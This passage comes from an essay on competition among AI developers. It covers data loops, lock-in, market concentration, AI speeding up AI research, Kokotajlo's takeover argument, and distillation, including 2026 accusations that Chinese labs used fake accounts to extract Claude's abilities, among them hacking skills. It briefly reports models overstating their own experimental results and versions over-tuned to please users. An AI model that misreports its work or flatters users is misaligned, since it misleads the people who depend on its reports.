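Dong and colleagues tested the effect of more data separately, with 30,000 to 200,000 samples, and saw no sign of performance leveling off. They argue that widespread use therefore creates a self-reinforcing moat. The test covered only one programming language and measured how closely the output matched reference code. Its largest dataset equaled about 7% of a day's requests, so the test provides little evidence on whether a company with 100 million users learns more than one with 10 million.

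Meta has run a similar loop for longer, with randomised trials. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team trained new versions partly on users' conversations. In each trial, some randomly chosen users got the new version for a week while others kept the old one. Seven of the eight releases increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. These results support the idea that a better model leads to more use, but the trials measured Meta's own users, not customers won from rivals.

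However, the team relied mostly on trained annotators, who compared and rewrote answers, because signals from users were noisy. Rivals can hire annotators too. To choose training examples, the team kept only two of the user signals it tried: a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation. It also rebuilt part of its training data from recent conversations for every version, which suggests that a large stock of old conversations is worth less than its size implies.

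One release, version 12, failed. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. After the release, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for the model's scores and limited this optimisation in later versions. Use then rose again.

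### Permission and substitutes

Tencent and Meta had easy access to their data, which came from developers at Tencent's own cloud business and from Meta's own apps. Business customers' data is harder to get. Narayanan and Kapur describe a data loop built on it as "as-yet-unrealized", because these customers have been reluctant to let AI developers train on their data. They add that one willing customer in each industry could be enough to start a loop. That would also make starting one easier for a follower, who would need to persuade only one customer in each industry.

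Substitutes can also remove a data advantage. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Dragon, once the most popular speech-recognition software, which became more accurate as it learned each user's voice. Many companies then began to offer newer systems, trained on existing databases, that worked for almost anyone with little or no training on the user's voice. Hagiu and Wright see no good substitute for TikTok's data on what its users like to watch.

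A company can also have a lot of data of the wrong kind. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, which made an AI agent for arranging meetings (and is unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI). The founder saw little threat from Google's huge store of emails and calendars because it contained no examples of people negotiating with an AI agent. Similarly, hundreds of millions of chatbot conversations may be of little use to a company building an agent to handle an insurer's claims.

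### What makes customers stay

Customers can switch models easily, but the products built on them are harder to replace. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that customers buy a service, which includes the software that runs the model, its connections to other tools, and guarantees about security and reliability. Rivals don't get these when a developer publishes its model's parameters.

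An assistant's memory of its user is the clearest case of within-user learning. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls memory the most potent form of lock-in so far and argues that its value grows faster than the amount remembered. Brcic calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and bases the growth claim on laws about networks of people. But one person's memories do not make the assistant better for anyone else, so this is not a network effect by Hagiu and Wright's definition. The paper has no data on how memory affects switching and leaves that to future work. An assistant might also learn most of what matters within a few weeks, as a smart thermostat does, so a new one could soon catch up.

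Narayanan and Kapur note that, besides memories, businesses build up document collections, search indexes, custom skills, tests and whole workflows built around one supplier's product. But they point out that much of the underlying data sits in systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP, where AI developers cannot easily reach it. If open standards make it easy to swap the software that coordinates agents, AI developers may gain little from this kind of lock-in.

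Agents that work alongside employees could tie customers more closely to a supplier. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major release designed to work like a digital worker. An agent that works with every team would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the customer would lose that knowledge by changing supplier. Narayanan and Kapur consider this the most speculative source of profit and expect businesses to resist it because they can foresee the dependence.

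Contracts bind customers more directly, through multi-year terms, spending commitments and prepaid credits. Before signing, experienced buyers can insist on the right to move their data. Bundling may be harder to resist, because Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that a business already pays for. This advantage goes to the company that sells the office software, even if its model is behind the leader's.

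Switching costs therefore protect existing market shares more than they widen a lead. They help the company that already has the customers, which may not be the one with the best model. To keep increasing its market share, a leader must also win a larger share of new customers than it has of existing ones, and memory and contracts do little to attract new customers.

### Customers with several suppliers

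Many customers already use more than one supplier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 53% had used at least three. The respondents came mainly from technology forums, and almost four fifths used AI daily, so they probably try more products than most people. The figures also include people who tried a second assistant only once.

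Two other surveys that Awan and colleagues cite support the pattern. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 US technology workers in early 2025 and found that 91% used a language model, 82% used ChatGPT and 16% used Claude. If all three percentages refer to the same group, at least 7% must have used both ChatGPT and Claude (82 + 16 − 91), which is over two fifths of Claude's users. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that most of their organisations were using several models at once.

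A customer with two suppliers can move work between them without starting from scratch. Both suppliers also see the customer's tasks and corrections, which reduces the leader's data advantage. But the customer could still give one supplier nearly all its work.

Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would move to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. If they did as they said, OpenAI's revenue from this group would fall by roughly a quarter to a half, depending on what the downgraders paid. These answers do not suggest strong lock-in, although people often threaten to leave and then stay.

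Habit may still matter. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who started with another tool rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of being first. The gap could also reflect who is in each group, since people who started with another assistant and still prefer it would rate ChatGPT lower.

### Whether the loop makes concentration inevitable

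Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026, *Minnesota Law Review*) sets out the argument before rejecting it. According to the argument, the leading companies pay for training runs that rivals cannot afford, then attract huge numbers of users by offering the models cheaply or for free. Data from those users improves the models, which attracts more users, until rivals cannot overcome even a small early lead. On this view, governments should act before the market consolidates, for example by regulating prices or funding competitors.

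Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare a possible $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion. The $1 billion figure leaves out most of the research needed to produce such a model. If we include the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training that year, the fixed cost was closer to $8 billion. Their stronger argument is that followers can train a nearly equal model some months later for much less.

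In response to the data loop argument, they say that user data is now "to a first approximation, irrelevant" to progress. Developers improve their best models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often in virtual environments that engineers build. They also argue that more user data brings diminishing returns and eventually does harm. As evidence, they cite a version of GPT-4o that became too eager to please after OpenAI trained it on users' preferences.

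The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about the amount of data. Like Meta's version 12, it shows that a company can optimise too hard for what users seem to like, which can happen with a small dataset or a large one. The point about reinforcement learning is stronger, but it doesn't make usage irrelevant. Reinforcement learning needs realistic tasks and ways to check the results, and businesses that use agents have both. Narayanan and Kapur say that customers' environments and private tests could help feed a data loop. Goldstein and Salib themselves accept that learning from real work may become important, such as when a model learns an electrician's job by directing a person over video, but they doubt that the amount of such data would be the limiting factor.

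OpenAI's record is better evidence against the loop. ChatGPT has had far more users than any rival chatbot for most of the time since 2022, so OpenAI should have gained the most from user data. Yet Anthropic, with far fewer users, caught up with it in revenue and tied with it for the top ECI score, so the number of users cannot have been decisive. Anthropic may still have gained more from a smaller amount of data from programmers than OpenAI did from a much larger amount of casual conversation.

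The market has also become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. If a data loop was helping the leader, other forces outweighed it.

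Still, four companies held 81% of that market in early 2026. The paper calls this moderate concentration, but it appears to use an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US competition authorities lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. Markets can also become concentrated without a data loop. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that a few companies would dominate because they control what others need to compete, such as computing infrastructure and private training data. They thought it was too early to say whether feedback from users would add to that advantage.

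## AI that does AI research, and models kept in-house

An AI company can use its best model to build the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, so the company's researchers find better methods and finish a stronger model sooner. The stronger model then speeds up their work again. None of this requires customers, so the company can use a model it has not released. In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all the hundredfold income gaps depended on progress that reinforced itself in this way.

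### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers ten times as productive speeds up progress by much less than ten times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to go twice as fast. If computing power grows no faster than before, all the extra speed has to come from better methods, which Cotra estimates would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use give 3.4 times, because methods account for only about two fifths of progress in their figures.

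Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so output rises with the square root of each. Tripling the rate of improvement with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

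That figure is hard to take literally. If AI can speed up only nine tenths of a researcher's work, total output can rise at most tenfold, however fast AI does that part. The staff may be describing the tasks where AI helps most.

Cotra's assumption also implies that more compute can make up for a weaker model. Suppose the leader's model multiplies its researchers' labour by ten and the follower's by five. With the same number of researchers, the follower can keep up if it has twice the leader's compute for experiments.

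### What a six-month lag contains

Suppose the research loop triples the speed of progress and a follower stays six months behind. The follower is then behind by what used to be eighteen months of progress. At the recent pace of 15 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points, and tripling that pace widens it to 22.5. If effective compute grows 11.5-fold a year, the same lag is a 3.4-fold difference in compute today and 39-fold at triple speed.

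However, whether the follower stays six months behind depends on which parts of the process speed up. In the earlier example, the leader gains 1.25 points each month, while the follower gains 1 point from its own research and closes 2.5% of the gap by copying.

| What becomes three times as fast | Gap once it settles | Lag once it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 8 months |
| Both developers' research | 30 points | 8 months |
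| Both developers' research, and copying | 10 points | 2.7 months |
| Only the leader's research | 110 points | 29 months |

The lag in months grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does. If copying speeds up along with research, the lead doesn't grow on either measure. These are long-run figures, and with copying at 2.5% a month, the gap takes more than two years to get halfway to its new level.

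AI could plausibly speed up some kinds of copying, such as reproducing a method from a published paper or guessing how a rival achieved a result. Other kinds depend on people changing jobs or leaking secrets, and faster research will not make those proportionally more frequent.

### Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progress is gradual and many projects contribute to it. He accepts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete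 by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo argues that a project can be ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, answering the usual objection that no project could. Each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and everyone can use the published ones. The project with the most hoarded discoveries is therefore ahead, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries.

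Kokotajlo also expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on and rely on investors' money while they use their discoveries themselves. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage.

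In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument, explaining that it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas private, the projects resemble two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

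Suppose the leader gains 10 ideas a month, 9 of them public, and the follower gains 9.9. The leader starts 60 ideas ahead, which is a lead of about six months. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the leader is 72 ideas ahead a year later, but the follower can gain 72 ideas in about three weeks.

Kokotajlo still holds that the lead needed for a decisive advantage also gets shorter as progress speeds up. In this example, thirty years of progress at the old pace is 3,600 ideas, so a lead of 72 is far too small. A leader would have to do much more of the research itself and keep it private. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

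### A follower six months behind

Gan combines the research loop and diffusion in one equation. The leader's capability *F* runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability, $F_B$, grows at the rate

$$\dot{F}_B = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed $a_B$. The factor $e^{\gamma t}$ is the growth in research capacity, which doubles every year because compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The function φ represents the research loop, which, with the same compute, makes research ten times as fast at capability 1 as at capability 0. The last term is diffusion, where δ is 10.6% a month.

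The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 at full speed. Because of the loop, it takes 15 months to reach 0.5 and only 3 more to reach 1.

The follower starts six months behind, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. If that research speed, *a*, stayed constant and the leader stopped when the gap was *G*, the follower would catch up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

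δG/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan's lag of six months and catch-up time of twelve months, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imply a ratio of about 4, so diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

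Two followers with the same lag can catch up at very different speeds. When Gan replaced diffusion entirely with the follower's own research but kept the six-month lag, the catch-up time fell from 12 months to 6, because research, unlike copying, doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It fell to 4.4 months when the follower also had as much compute as the leader.

Secrecy lengthens the catch-up time in this model. Halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to only 13.3 months. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

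### Using the leader's model against it

In Gan's equation, the speed of the follower's research depends on the follower's own model. But a follower could buy access to the leader's released model and have it write code and run experiments. This differs from distillation because the follower doesn't train on the model's outputs. If every company can use the same model for research, the research loop gives the leader no advantage over the others.

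Gan's numbers suggest that using the leader's model would make the follower's research only about 14% faster at the start, because the gap is small. If the follower were still six months behind when the leader reached capability 1, using the leader's model would make the follower's research about five times as fast.

The leader can respond by withholding its best model. It can use the model internally for months before releasing it, offer it only to selected customers, or sell a weaker version. Suppose each year of progress in the model that assists research doubles the speed of that research. A leader that keeps each model to itself for three months then does research 19% faster than a follower using the latest released model. If the leader gains 2.5 ECI points a month, the gap grows by nearly 5 points a year, not counting any copying by the follower. If the leader keeps each model in-house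 for six months, the gap grows by almost 9 points a year.

Keeping a model in-house gives a company an advantage only if no other company releases an equally good one. When two companies are nearly tied, either can remove the other's advantage by selling its own model to everyone.

Keeping a model in-house also loses a company sales. The estimates from OpenRouter imply that a company with 27% of that marketplace would lose about 40% of its share in three months without a new release. Investors could cover the loss for a while, as Kokotajlo expected. A company can also keep its customers by releasing a model that is better than its rivals' models but weaker than the one its own researchers use.

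Companies do hold models back, though not always to stay ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. That June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it announced a model of the same class for general use. Even when the stated reason is security, a restriction like this gives a company's own researchers some weeks with a model that most rivals cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has an internal model a further step beyond GPT-6.2.

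Companies also withhold what they know. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the opposite extreme, in which every company publishes its findings at once and none can get ahead.

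Public indexes mostly score models that outsiders can use. If the leader withholds its models for longer than its rivals do, the indexes understate its lead, which can grow even while the gap between released models stays the same.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors on text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

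*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

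AI assistance is one possible cause of the change, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary one. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.2 had hardly any better loss than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. If so, part of the fall is a one-time recovery, and the rate should drop again.

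METR's study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence about AI assistance. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, Anthropic's pace without that help would be about 1.2 times its old one. Redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

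AI has done much worse when it has to produce the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

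These results are compatible with METR's estimate. Researchers can work much faster when AI writes code and runs experiments while they choose what to try. But if people still supply most of the ideas, a follower can reduce the leader's lead by hiring those people, which would not work if the ideas came from the leader's model. Epoch AI tested only one method, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the shortfall.

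### Why a faster company may not have a bigger lead

A company can double its pace without widening its lead. Its rivals may have sped up as much, or it may have been behind and used the extra speed to catch up.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by company and thinks that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed effect of the same training methods, with AI assistance contributing less than METR believes.

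The timing of OpenAI's acceleration supports the first half of this account. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The second half is harder to test because the evidence that persuaded METR is not public. When METR included models from every developer, the recent speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. METR suggests other explanations, such as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low.

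Even on nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI and would have a growing lead if both kept their present pace. But OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since February. If that carries over to capability, OpenAI may have sped up again.

The loss records cannot show which company is ahead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which also falls over time. But companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't necessarily equivalent to 0.76 at another. Loss also doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

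### A wait before using a stronger model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the research loop directly. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

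Suppose a new model would double a leader's pace from 1.25 to 2.5 ECI points a month. Waiting two to three months to use it would leave the leader 2.5 to 3.75 points lower than if it had used the model immediately. If followers had to wait just as long when they reached the same level, their lag in months would not change. But a follower in a country without the rule would gain on the leader.

Gan tests a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers may use only a model from some months earlier. The scenario assumes that racing at full speed carries a high risk of catastrophe. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but if a rival country keeps racing, the rule raises the total risk from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader most towards the end, when better models speed up research most, and the rival can then catch up. In Gan's equations, using a two-month-old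 model slows research by about 6% near the start of the 18 months and about 60% near the end.

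## How followers catch up

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can stay close only by getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method doubles what both get from a chip, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

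### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for ways to use less computing power and memory. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. A small developer can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost the leader.

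Epoch AI still expects the leaders to invent more. They have more compute for experiments, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. They also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders' pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how performance rises with compute.

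Small savings rarely become well known, so a list of breakthroughs may understate followers' contributions. But DeepSeek published both of its methods, so companies with ten times its compute could use them too.

### Copying the leader's methods

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew its design only in outline built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3%, about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as Google DeepMind.

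Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the first version of R1 12 points behind o1 on a combined score for that period's benchmarks. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1 appeared. These delays understate OpenAI's lead, since it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

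Copying also takes time, even when the follower knows exactly what to do. If a new training run lasts three months, the frontier gains nearly four ECI points in that time. Leaders copy too. Economists estimate that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this estimate is not directly comparable, but doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

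Copying usually helps followers more than the leader, because a company can copy only what it doesn't already know, and the leader usually has the least to learn. But copying does not particularly favour companies with little compute. Google and Anthropic also built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1, so OpenAI lost its lead in the method to rivals with plenty of compute as well as those with little.

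### Training on the leader's outputs

A follower can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to write practice problems or grade its own model. Epoch AI considers distillation the best explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, because it mainly benefits the company with the weaker model.

Distillation does not take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The results below give each model's size in active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA graduate-level science questions.

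| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH, so judging by that test alone, distillation seems to provide nearly the same ability in a model a fifth the size. But it keeps only about 70% on AIME and GPQA, and even the largest Qwen model scores 13% lower than R1 on GPQA. MATH is easy enough that R1 gets almost everything right, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Epoch AI found savings in training compute of several times on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH.

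Gains from distillation also vary between kinds of reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation usually improved a model but did little on three tasks, including one on spotting invalid arguments. On some tasks, at least one model did worse after distillation. A follower that picks its training examples to suit popular tests can therefore match the leader's scores without matching its general ability.

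Evidence across many tests suggests smaller savings from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Sernau's 2023 memo relied on the same kind of preference test, which made small models look closer to the frontier than they were.

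Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. A follower must still build its own practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning, because a model cannot learn everything about reasoning by imitation.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

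Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. The companies focused on Claude's coding, reasoning and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies mainly from network addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

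Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The February figures therefore do not show that DeepSeek depended much on Claude.

Anthropic's later counts were far higher. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised Alibaba's total to 151 million and named seven Chinese developers.

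| Company | February statement | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Besides getting training data from Claude, Alibaba used it to help with its research on model design and to build its reinforcement learning environments.

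Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check the records behind its counts. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) gives its account some support. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) goes further than Anthropic, naming six developers and calling distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. Counting exchanges also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

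China's commerce ministry replied in September that the accusations were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common practice and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Its statement did not mention the fake accounts, which are the main difference between what Anthropic calls legitimate and illicit distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the claims as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered their request for comment.

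### What the restrictions have done so far

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the text less useful for training. The company has also made it harder to extract hidden reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The three US agencies recommended that companies share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

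The safeguards seem to have some effect. Zhipu missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

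Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot made a similar switch, distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A follower needs access to only one strong model, so a leader's safeguards protect only its lead over the best model that a rival leaves open to distillation.

The Commerce Department's November rule also affects distillation, since a company needs chips to train on the model outputs it has collected. Suppliers of American chips now need a licence if an overseas data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). That limit is less than a thousandth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

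### Staff, papers and open weights

Followers can gain knowledge by hiring rivals' researchers. Meta did this, offering pay on the scale of star athletes'. According to *The Warring States Period*, its model Muse Spark 1.1 made it competitive again for the price, though not a leader. Meta also had computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, so hiring doesn't explain all of its recovery.

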